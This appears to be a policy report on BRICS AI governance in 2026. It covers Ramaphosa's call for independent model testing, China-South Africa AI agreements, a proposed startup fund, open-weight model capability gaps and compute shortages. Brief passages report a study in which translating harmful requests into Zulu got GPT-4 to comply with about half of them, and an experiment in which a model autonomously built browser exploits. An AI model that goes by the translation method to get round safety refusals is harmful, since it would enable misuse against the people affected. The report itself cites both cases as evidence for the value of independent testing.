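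BRICS governments have some leverage as customers. One of Ramaphosa's comparisons was with pharmaceuticals, where a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the trial data. A health ministry could likewise refuse to buy a diagnostic model until the BRICS body had tested it. Each government could do this under its own procurement rules, without a treaty.

African testers would also find problems that others miss. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with about half of a set of harmful requests by translating them into Zulu, although it refused nearly all of them in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but they still have less data and fewer staff for Zulu than for English, and South Africa has millions of Zulu speakers.

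Human control is the easiest part, because governments can write principles without access to any model. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it roughly means that a person should decide when to use force. In a welfare office it could mean that an official must approve any decision to stop someone's payments. Ramaphosa didn't say whether he also meant military systems, which the Rio statement and both new UN bodies leave out.

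His most useful comparison for incident reporting is with aviation. When an airliner crashes, international rules require the country where it happened to investigate and to notify the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered. The purpose is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. An AI version would need a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline, and an office to receive the reports. It would also need national laws, because a BRICS decision can't bind companies.

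The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so the companies have some practice, but they report to one authority under one legal system. Sharing the details with eleven governments would be riskier, because a description of how someone misused a model could help others do the same.

Safeguards that tighten as models become more capable depend on the evaluations. A regulator or company decides in advance that, for example, a model able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen needs tighter limits on who may use it and better protection against theft. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, and other developers followed. Such a rule is hard to apply to open weights because a developer can't recall them after release. A strict version would restrict what China could put in Xi's open-source community. Ramaphosa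 did not address this conflict, and BRICS would have to settle it before adopting both the safeguards and the open-source community.

Sovereign AI capacity is a country's ability to build, run and control AI systems without depending on a foreign supplier. The word "simultaneous" in Ramaphosa's demand matters because developing countries have reason to fear that they will get the rules but never the money, and will have to comply with standards for technology they can't afford. Investment would also help with testing, since evaluators need computers that can run large models. In the same speech, Ramaphosa supported gradually expanding the New Development Bank, but he did not suggest that it should pay for AI.

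### The UN panel and the search for support

The UN scientific panel only reviews existing research, so a BRICS body that tested models and published the results would complement it. The two would overlap if the BRICS body also wrote general reports on AI's risks, and BRICS leaders had warned against such duplication in Rio. Ramaphosa didn't mention the panel in New Delhi.

He had previously relied more on the United Nations. In a speech to BRICS leaders during South Africa's G20 presidency, which ran until November 2025, he said UN principles on AI could be a basis for regulation, according to the Presidency's text. He also mentioned a G20 task force on AI that South Africa had set up. His 2026 proposal is much more ambitious, since governments can agree on principles without seeing inside any model.

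BRICS could start small by linking national testing institutes so they can share methods. India and China both set up AI safety bodies in 2025. Ramaphosa praised the BRICS Vaccine Research and Development Centre, which works roughly this way, but did not offer it as a model. A network would be weaker than a single body because China's institute would presumably test China's models, but a network would not need a treaty or a new headquarters.

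There is no clear sign that another member backed Ramaphosa's proposal. Xinhua quoted it without saying whether China supported it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Ramaphosa on the same day. According to IANS's *PM Modi, South African President Ramaphosa discuss bilateral ties, global issues* (2026), Modi listed digital public infrastructure and emerging technologies among the topics they had reviewed, but not AI testing. The closest thing to support was the BRICS science academies' earlier suggestion of a network that could benchmark AI tools.

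The official text of Ramaphosa's speech mentions neither China nor open source, so it doesn't support the headline under which Patel (2026) reported it, *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*. He may have praised Xi's offer elsewhere during the summit, but his own proposal was for something different.

China's view matters most, because its companies make most of the strong models in BRICS countries and it takes the chair in 2027. Its officials' statements have been mixed. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told a forum in Shanghai on 12 September that technology is "a double-edged sword" and called for governance that manages the risks, according to SAnews' *China seeks deeper science and innovation cooperation with SA* (2026). He named privacy violations, abuse of data and fragmented governance as risks, but not loss of control or biological weapons, which worried Ramaphosa.

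What the other members had done on AI before the summit gives some idea of how they might respond:

- **Brazil** would probably be sympathetic. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would impose duties on developers and users of high-risk AI.
- **Russia** has been more interested in building AI jointly. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin announced an alliance of AI developers from BRICS and other countries, which would help Russia get round Western sanctions.
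- **The United Arab Emirates** develops its own open-weight models and agreed with the United States in 2025 to build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be wary of sharing technical details with China if that put its supply of American chips at risk.
- **Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia** mostly use models made elsewhere, so they would benefit from test results that they did not have to pay for alone.
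- **Iran** has little access to advanced chips because of sanctions, and would presumably care more about the investment than the testing.

These are inferences from older policies, and a government may behave differently when a concrete text is on the table.

### What China and South Africa have agreed

China and South Africa have worked together on science under an agreement signed in 1999. They upgraded their general relationship in September 2024 and named AI as one of the areas to develop. Since then they have held many meetings on AI, a few of which led to signed documents.

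| Item | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS course on AI in three Chinese cities | September 2024 | Held, with a South African official attending |
| AI agreement between the two science ministries | 2025 | Agreed |
| Letter of intent with Huawei | 2025 | Signed, but not a purchase contract |
| Memorandum on AI after the communications minister's visit | 2025 | Discussed; both sides agreed to advance it |
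| Satellite broadband with a Chinese state company | 2025 | Discussed |
| Founding membership of WAICO, China's new AI organisation | July 2026 | Joined |
| Joint research centres and closer work on AI | July and September 2026 | Discussed |
| AI Talent Development and Innovation Centre in South Africa | November 2026 | Announced; preparations under way |

Training is the oldest part of what China offered. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) describes a 20-day course on AI technology and governance, run by a BRICS innovation centre in the Chinese city of Xiamen. One participant was Dipuo Mazibuko, a deputy director in South Africa's communications department, who had never travelled abroad before.

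On a visit to China in 2025, science minister Blade Nzimande reached an AI agreement with the Chinese science ministry, and his department signed a letter of intent with the telecoms company Huawei on AI, research and innovation, according to iAfrica. The South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026) describes the letter as aimed at "deploying and localising" advanced technology in South Africa, though "localising" could mean anything from translating user manuals to manufacturing in the country.

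Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, went to China the same year to look for investment. iAfrica reported that both sides agreed to advance a memorandum on AI in education, farming and public services, but did not report that they had signed it. His delegation also joined a discussion with Chinese companies on broadband, cheap devices and digital skills, according to ITWeb. The Chinese branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks hosted the discussion.

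The two ministers come from rival parties in a coalition government. Nzimande is a veteran leader of the South African Communist Party, while Malatsi belongs to the liberal Democratic Alliance. In August 2026 Malatsi rejected the idea that South Africa must side with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*). A Chinese official who asks the two departments about South Africa's AI policy may therefore get different answers.

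Deputy President Paul Mashatile welcomed "growing cooperation" on AI at a high-level commission with China in March 2026, according to African News Agency's *Mashatile stresses the importance of South Africa China cooperation* (2026). He had also seen agreement on more joint research projects. In *Closing remarks by Deputy President Paul Mashatile*, he called the commission the "apex mechanism" for relations between the two countries, so it would have been a natural place to announce a specific AI project.

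In July Nzimande attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China launched WAICO. South Africa is a founding member, according to allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026). Its membership brings the number of BRICS members in WAICO to at least six and gives South Africa another place to raise its evaluation proposal.

Nzimande returned to Shanghai in September for the Pujiang Innovation Forum, where South Africa was the first African "country of honour". He announced closer collaboration on AI, joint research centres, astronomy, quantum computing and cybersecurity. allAfrica had reported nearly the same list from his July meeting with Yin, so the talks had probably made little progress in two months. *SA hails successful showing at China innovation forum* (SAnews, 2026) reports that the ministers also reviewed a memorandum their countries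 had signed during the G20 in 2025. SAnews doesn't give the memorandum's subject, so it may or may not be about AI.

The most concrete project, the AI talent centre, came after the BRICS summit. South Africa's deputy science minister, Nomalungelo Gina, discussed it with a Chinese vice-minister in Wuhan on 11 November. The centre is meant to close gaps in digital skills, build capacity for innovation and increase work with Chinese institutions, according to the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation's *South Africa (SA), China widen cooperation in artificial intelligence*. The department expects a Chinese technical team to visit to make a first assessment. It has not given a site, a cost or an opening date.

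None of these items gives South Africa a data centre, cloud service or model of its own. Huawei has sold cloud services from Johannesburg since 2019, but as an ordinary business. South Africans can use Chinese open-weight models on the same terms as everyone else. The two governments have arranged mostly training and research contacts, which are useful but fall well short of sovereign AI capacity.

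### What China offers other countries

Li Xiuquan, a director at a Chinese state research institute, made a wider offer to the Global South in Shanghai on the eve of the summit. He pointed to open-source models, exchange programmes and about 30,000 public datasets for training AI, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: China Seeks Deeper AI Cooperation With Global South* (2026). Li did not specify the datasets' languages or licences, which matter more than their number to, for example, a developer in Lagos who needs recorded Hausa speech.

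Li also mentioned an AI action plan for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas investment programme) and a three-year training programme for South-East Asia. China has published the action plan and announced the training programme. The training programme should reach Indonesia, a BRICS member, and the partner countries Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam.

The China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation says it has held 55 events that matched AI companies with possible customers, China Daily reported. The centre doesn't say how many of the events led to contracts.

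At a summit with African leaders in September 2024, Xi promised Africa as a whole 20 digital demonstration projects and a digital technology cooperation centre. The November meeting in Wuhan brought together governments, businesses and researchers from China and African countries, according to People's Daily Online's *South Africa to deepen sci-tech cooperation with China* (2026).

Some African governments have gone further than South Africa and let Chinese companies build their digital infrastructure. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, to move government data back from servers abroad. Nigeria, a BRICS partner, also borrowed from a Chinese state bank for a network and data-centre project carried out by Huawei. These data centres hold government records and were not designed for training large AI models, but they show that China can deliver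 hardware when a government borrows to pay for it.

### Testing the products of a supplier you need

South Africa wants to test AI systems independently, but it also wants help from China, which makes many of them. If Chinese institutions train South Africa's specialists, fund its laboratory and supply its models, its testers may hesitate to publish a bad result about a Chinese product. Even if they publish it, the result is of little use to a hospital that has no other system to switch to.

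China's wealth makes the relationship very unequal. Yin told the Shanghai forum that China spends more than 3.92 trillion yuan on research and development, which is more than South Africa's annual output. Nzimande said developing countries must be "co-designers of technology" and co-owners of the industries built on it, and he wanted the forum to produce joint laboratories and commercial partnerships (SAnews, *Global South must co-own technologies of the future*, 2026). So far the talks have produced neither part-ownership of a Chinese model nor a promise of it.

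Researchers who study African technology disagreed about foreign suppliers long before the summit. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, argued in a 2020 article on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa that imported AI is poorly suited to African problems, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. She was writing about Western companies, but her argument applies to suppliers from any foreign country.

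Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, reached a less alarming conclusion in a 2019 book about China's role in the African internet. He found that Chinese companies had mostly built what African governments asked for, so Kenya and Ethiopia ended up with different systems. On his account, a government that knows what it wants can use Chinese help without copying Chinese policy. That is encouraging for South Africa, which has strong courts and a free press, but less so for citizens of a country whose government asks for surveillance.

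South Africa depends on foreign technology, but not yet on a single supplier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run cloud data centres there, and its companies use both American and Chinese models. Having several suppliers makes independent testing more useful, because a ministry can compare their products and reject the worst.

Chinese open-weight models are also easier to test than closed American ones. But if South African ministries used a Chinese cloud service instead, their testers would have to ask the company for access, as they would with an American one.

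The planned AI centre would be a good place to reconcile the two aims. South Africa could insist that the centre teach evaluation and let its staff test models from any country and publish what they find. Pretoria is in a reasonable position to ask for this now, before the Chinese technical team finishes its assessment and the two governments settle the terms.

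## The proposed startup fund and the incubator network

Ramaphosa wanted investment in sovereign AI capacity to accompany any new rules. The nearest thing to an investment plan in the reported text of the New Delhi Declaration is a possible fund for startups. According to Business Standard's *Brics 2026* (2026), the leaders welcomed "the establishment of the Brics Incubator Network" but only "further consideration" of a BRICS Startup Innovation Fund, which does not exist yet. Incubators give new companies advice, workspace and introductions, and sometimes a little money.

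Some headlines did not show that the fund and the network were at different stages. Business Standard's headline described the declaration as backing "startup fund, incubator network". News Today's *Startup fund, digital agriculture among key BRICS outcomes* (2026) listed the fund as an outcome two weeks before the leaders met, although the article's text called it "proposed".

Prime Minister Narendra Modi also spoke of a proposal at the open session on 13 September, saying "we proposed a special fund for startups and innovation" to help spread solutions that can work on a large scale, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. RIA, in its headline, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti attributed the proposal to the BRICS countries. Modi may have meant only India, which had put the idea forward the month before, but the meaning of "we" is unclear from the pronoun alone, which is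 translated from Hindi.

### From Indore to New Delhi

The foreign ministers said in their May 2026 document that they wanted BRICS to help startups and smaller firms get better access to finance, markets, technology and skills, The Mainstream reported. The following week, young entrepreneurs from BRICS countries met in Indore, India, at what Asianet Newsable's *India hosts BRICS Youth Council meeting on entrepreneurship in Indore* describes as a working group on entrepreneurship. According to the Indian government's youth portal, MY Bharat, the meeting would include workshops, site visits and mentoring, and participants were expected to agree on a recommendation.

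The fund had a name by early August. The industry ministers met in Jaipur and adopted a joint declaration, according to SuperKalam (2026), a study guide for Indian civil service candidates. Another guide, GetMarks' *10th BRICS Industry Ministers’ Meeting under India’s BRICS Chairship 2026*, lists a Startup Action Plan among the results and describes the Incubator Network and the fund separately, as India's proposals. Study guides condense heavily, but the GetMarks account is consistent with later events.

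The BRICS trade ministers, also in Jaipur, agreed on principles for credit to small businesses and wanted to close the "trade finance gap", according to the Indian government's press office (PIB, 2026). Trade finance covers an exporter between shipping goods and getting paid. It is of little use to a software company with no sales, which needs investors who can afford to lose their money.

Two weeks later, at the science ministers' meeting in Chennai, the Indian minister Jitendra Singh invited the other members to identify practical areas for cooperation, including innovation financing and startup partnerships (Webindia123's *India calls for deeper BRICS cooperation in frontier technologies, innovation financing* (2026)). Since India was still asking for ideas on financing three weeks before the summit, the members had probably not agreed on a fund by then.

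On 28 August News Today reported that India's year as chair had produced twenty major initiatives, including a "new" Digital Agriculture Network and a "proposed" startup fund. In September the leaders left the fund as a proposal. Over the same five weeks, the Incubator Network went from an Indian proposal to something the leaders described as established. The speed of this change suggests that establishing the network required little more than agreement to take part.

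### The network and the other startup bodies

| Body | Origin | Position at the September summit |
|---|---|---|
| Startup Forum | India's year as chair in 2021 | Exists; the leaders "appreciate" its strengthening |
| Startup Knowledge Hub | Online launch in January 2025 | Exists as a website |
| Incubator Network | Indian proposal of 2026 | The leaders welcome its establishment |
| Youth Startup Platform | 2026 | The leaders back it; launch still to come |
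| Startup Innovation Fund | Indian proposal of 2026 | Under consideration |

The Incubator Network is supposed to connect incubators and "national nodal agencies", the offices that each government names as its contact points, so that companies can reach customers in other BRICS countries. A BRICS innovation plan for 2025–2030 had already included "incubator-to-incubator" networking. The plan also promised "particular efforts" to keep the steering committees of two earlier initiatives, the iBRICS Network and BRICS Techtransfer, "active and result oriented", which suggests that those committees may not have been very active.

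The Youth Startup Platform will be a website where young scientists and founders can meet and arrange voluntary exchanges. Hindustan Times' *Brics nations to explore new university ranking system, back start-ups* (2026) says that members "will" launch it. The leaders want to align the platform with the fund, which they have not yet decided to create, so part of the platform's purpose depends on that decision.

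The Startup Forum promotes contacts between founders, investors and officials. For its session of 31 January 2025, India asked each country to nominate ten startups for an online showcase, according to *BRICS Startup Forum 2025* (2025), a concept note from Startup India, the Indian government's startup programme. The published agenda ran for an hour and three quarters. It set aside an hour for speeches by ministers and included no slot for the startups.

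Officials launched the Knowledge Hub at that session. It is a small site on the Startup India portal that profiles each BRICS country using information from its government. The site lists the same figures for Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 37,400 startups and 11 "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion), which looks like a copying error. It also lists more than 31,900 startups for South Africa in one line and more than 600 in another. Founders could use the site to look up incubators, in Cairo for example, but investors would want better data.

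### How the fund is meant to work

The leaders want the fund to address "financing gaps" at different stages of a startup's life by encouraging voluntary contributions from public and private sources, Business Standard reports. A startup typically begins with its founders' savings or a grant, sells shares to early investors to pay for a first product, and raises larger sums once it has customers. One common gap comes before the first sales, and another comes later, when the company needs more money than local investors can supply. Brazilian founders often face the later gap and have to seek funding abroad, according to *Fundo do Brics para startups pode abrir nova rota de capital* (Azevedo, 2026).

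Public money can help because governments can accept risks that private investors won't. Central University's *Knowledge is power once again*, a Russian report on funding innovation in BRICS countries, recommends combining public and private money to reduce the risk of early research, then connecting the members' capital markets so that successful companies can raise larger sums. The proposed fund follows at least the first of these recommendations.

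"Encouraging" voluntary finance leaves open whether the fund would hold any money. The members could pool their money and hire a manager to choose companies. Each government could instead support only its own companies in joint projects, much as BRICS research programmes already work. Or the fund could invest in private venture funds and let them choose the companies. India has invested this way domestically since 2016 through a state-owned development bank, so Indian officials may have had that model in mind.

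A jointly financed fund would help the poorer members most but would be the hardest option to agree on. China's economy is larger than those of the other ten members combined, so contributions in proportion to GDP would make China the main investor in a fund that India proposed. The founders of the New Development Bank avoided this problem by taking equal shares, but an equal contribution that is trivial for China could be a serious expense for Ethiopia.

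The fund's size, sources of money and criteria for choosing companies were still under discussion at the summit, according to *BRICS aposta em rede de incubadoras e discute fundo de apoio*, an article in Bahia Notícias, whose reporter attended at the Indian government's invitation. The fund's size would matter much more to some members than to others. Startup India's profiles put venture capital investment in 2024 at just over $164 million in South Africa and $329 million in Egypt. A $200 million BRICS fund, for example, would be very large for either country but barely noticeable in China.

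The coverage of the summit doesn't name a manager either, who would decide which companies get the money. It is also unclear from the coverage whether startups from partner countries could apply. Azevedo describes a fund for companies from member states that would also encourage entrepreneurship among the partners.

A fund in dollars would suit most investors, but it would give the US government power over the fund's payments. Using local currencies would reduce that power, and Outlook Business' *India's SME Exports To Get A BRICS Fillip* points out that settling trade in them could lower conversion costs for small businesses. But a Brazilian startup that receives rupees would still have to find someone willing to accept them.

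The leaders set no deadline for their "further consideration" of the fund. Much of that work will presumably fall to China as the next chair. Xi Jinping's five initiatives did not include the fund, though China may still support it. India, which wanted the fund most, will no longer be setting the agenda.

On 20 November, Sameep Shastri, chairman of the BRICS Chamber of Commerce and Industry, said that markets in BRICS and its partner countries gave Indian startups room to expand. He expected cross-border partnerships to play a part in the startups' next phase of growth (Webindia123's *BRICS+ markets offer Indian startups room to expand, says BRICS CCI chairman* (2026)). His remarks show some business interest in the network's aims but don't commit any government to the fund.

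### How much of this concerns AI

The startup passages that Business Standard quotes from the declaration do not mention AI. The leaders agreed to foster "startup-led innovation" through industrial parks and other national programmes, aiming to raise manufacturing exports, transfer technology and help small firms reach markets. They also encouraged members to involve young researchers and startups through an existing forum and prize. AI companies could benefit from any of these measures, as could companies in other fields.

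The clearest connection is in Azevedo's report that India, as chair, wanted the fund to support AI, digital infrastructure, health, clean energy, and solutions to urban and climate problems. That list covers a large share of technology startups, and the other members may not share India's preference. In Chennai, Singh likewise mentioned AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials as technologies that are changing economies.

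The Knowledge Hub doesn't focus on AI either. Only China's and South Africa's profiles list it among their leading startup sectors, while Brazil's mentions it as a promising technology. Many of the figures date from 2024 or early 2025, so the profiles probably understate AI's current importance.

BRICS has also kept its industrial AI work separate from its startup work. According to BRICS, the industry ministers noted the launch of the Knowledge Hub in May 2025 but created a different initiative on "sovereign AI" for industry. The fund would therefore have no share reserved for AI startups. They might still receive much of the money, because private investors would provide part of it and have been keen on AI.

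### An AI startup looking for money abroad

Suppose a company in Bengaluru has built a system that lets farmers ask for advice by phone in Kannada, a language of southern India. The company wants to raise $2 million to add Zulu and Amharic and sell the service in South Africa and Ethiopia.

The Incubator Network could help with the first steps. An incubator in Durban could introduce the company to Zulu speakers who would record training data, find a farmers' cooperative for a trial, and explain how to register a business. This help costs little and is valuable to a founder who is unknown in the country. But incubators rarely have $2 million to invest, so the company would need other investors.

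Abu Dhabi would be a sensible place to start. The United Arab Emirates puts few restrictions on moving capital, and its state investors already own stakes in Indian technology companies. A good introduction might be enough, without a BRICS fund or any change in the law.

An investor in Johannesburg would have to comply with South Africa's exchange controls, which limit how residents move money abroad. The Knowledge Hub's profile lists them as an obstacle for startups, along with intellectual property and visa rules. For an investment of this size, the exchange controls would probably mean paperwork and delay, not a refusal. Only the South African government can simplify the procedure, though the network could explain it.

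A Chinese investor would face a higher barrier. In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it, a rule plainly aimed at China. A startup with six months' cash can't wait long for a decision. The Chinese investor would also need clearance at home to send the money out, and no incubator can waive either requirement.

A BRICS fund might be exempt from the Indian rule, depending on its legal form. In December 2020, India amended its rules so that a multilateral bank or fund it belongs to does not count as an investor from any particular country. A fund that the members set up by treaty could therefore probably invest Chinese money in Bengaluru without the special approval. Chinese venture capital firms investing alongside Indian ones under a loose arrangement would probably still need it.

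Russian money would be even harder to get to the startup. American and European sanctions cover Russia's largest banks, and an Indian bank might refuse the transfer for fear of losing its own access to dollars. BRICS governments can't lift those sanctions, and even the New Development Bank, which they own, put new business in Russia on hold in March 2022. The startup would also have reason to decline the money, since it probably rents its computers from an American cloud company.

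An actual fund would help most if the company had been founded in Addis Ababa. The Indian founders have a large home market and several sources of capital, but investors may turn away an Ethiopian founder because they see little profit in an Amharic service for small farmers. A fund willing to invest the first $500,000 and accept a lower return could make the project possible, and its checks on the company might reassure private investors. The Incubator Network can introduce the Ethiopian founder to those investors, but it can't take on the risk that deters them.

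## What AI models and computing power the members can supply

The BRICS leaders called in New Delhi for better access to AI resources without saying who would supply them. China is the only member whose open-weight models come close to the world's best. No member has chips to spare. China is short of them, and most of the others depend on the American company Nvidia.

### How far the best Chinese model trails

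In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka used an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that places old and new models on a common scale. He measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched Kimi's score. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

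The gap depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. An average is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the best model in any laboratory is probably greater.

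BRICS members that would rather not use a Chinese model can choose an American open-weight one, but would give up some performance. Raschka put the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison dates from October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

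Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own tests. In July, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two slightly older Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate is fairly believable because two organisations got overlapping ranges from different tests.

Open models can do harm even with a lag of half a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. President Cyril Ramaphosa's worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks therefore applies to models that anyone can already download.

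### What the scores leave out

Public benchmark scores probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers can tune a model to a public test deliberately, or the questions can end up in its training data. Both are harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap may also be larger on private tests because they cover harder skills.

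Epoch AI also tested six leading models on 11 tasks taken from its own staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which the closed models handled best. The trial was small, was limited to one research group and predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it resembles office work more than most benchmarks do.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on a second Artificial Analysis index at its launch in October, against 58 for the leader. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. New closed models released in November explain at least part of the change. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in this index from time to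 time, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

A lag of a few months hardly matters for most of a ministry's work. A model about as good as the best closed one of early September can translate letters, summarise reports and draft replies. The missing information about languages is a bigger problem, because a hospital in Durban can learn little about how well a model answers in Zulu from a high score on tests written mostly in English.

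### China's shortage of compute

Researchers compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The best public case study of Chinese compute is a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

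Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the data center's power capacity. They assessed the cooling units on and around the buildings, since cooling capacity limits how much power the computers can draw, and estimated 286 megawatts across four buildings. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the buildings were running. They then estimated which chips Huawei would have installed, using estimates of its sales and allowing four months between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type.

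The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, but even the top of its range of 36,000 to 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Peak speed also overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice, because their software is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

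The national figures are similarly lopsided. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these shares on customs records and includes the chips China makes for itself.

Smuggling could mean that China's share is underestimated. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 chips. That is small compared with the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

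American export controls cause much of the shortage, because they limit China's access to both chips and the equipment to make them. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

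Beijing's own policy may be causing part of the shortage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that stock would have more than seven times Horinger's peak computing power. China presumably wants its companies to keep buying from Huawei.

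The other BRICS members were affected a week after the summit, when Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand inside China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The cloud platform that President Xi Jinping offered would need the same scarce chips if it included computing power for AI.

### The American rule of November 2026

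Chinese companies could get round the export controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. The US government moved to stop this on 19 November 2026 with a rule that applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the details.

Anyone who supplies advanced American AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, which include Russia and Iran. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so this is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of Horinger. Operators can't avoid the threshold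 by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also affects BRICS governments that have no Chinese tenants. It requires licences for shipping advanced chips to the members Brazil and Indonesia and the partner countries Malaysia and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. It also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India and South Africa are not among the countries added.

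For the five newly added countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement as long as the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian ministry can. Buyers who need a licence can still get chips if the US government approves, but the process takes time. The exemption also works against sovereign AI capacity, since it favours renting from an American company over owning the machines.

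The rule may affect Brazil differently, through a large data centre that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, announced for the state of Ceará in 2025. If the site needs advanced American chips above the threshold, the supplier will have to apply for a licence.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the measure as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The remote-access part does not apply to a government that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, because that government is not providing compute to a Chinese company. But Chinese developers will have less compute for training, which may delay the next open-weight models. Chinese government limits on model releases would have a similar effect. The American rule is interim and open to public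 comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

### Compute in the other members

If the United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent, the other ten BRICS members share the remaining 18 per cent, roughly, with Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the rest of the world. There is no reliable breakdown for most of them. The largest figures in circulation are for planned capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced sites of a gigawatt or more, each of which would need about six times the power that Horinger's computers use now.

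| Member | Chips in place or on order | Announced sites of 1 GW or more |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 38,000 in the public pool (late 2025) | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | No reliable total | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | No reliable total | 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW |
| Brazil | No reliable total | 1.5 GW and 1 GW |
| South Africa | About 3,000 Nvidia chips planned in 2025 | None listed |
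| Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran | No reliable total | None listed |

India's public pool is the best documented. By late 2025 it had about 38,000 chips by the government's count, available at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In February 2026 the government promised 20,000 more. The pool mixes several makes and ages of chip, but even if all 38,000 matched an H100, they would provide less than half of Horinger's computing power.

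The pool has helped produce Indian models. At the AI Impact Summit in February, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI presented two models trained for Indian languages, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Kimi has about 27 times as many parameters as the larger one. The larger model does not match the world's best, but it may be good enough for uses such as a state government's chatbot in Marathi.

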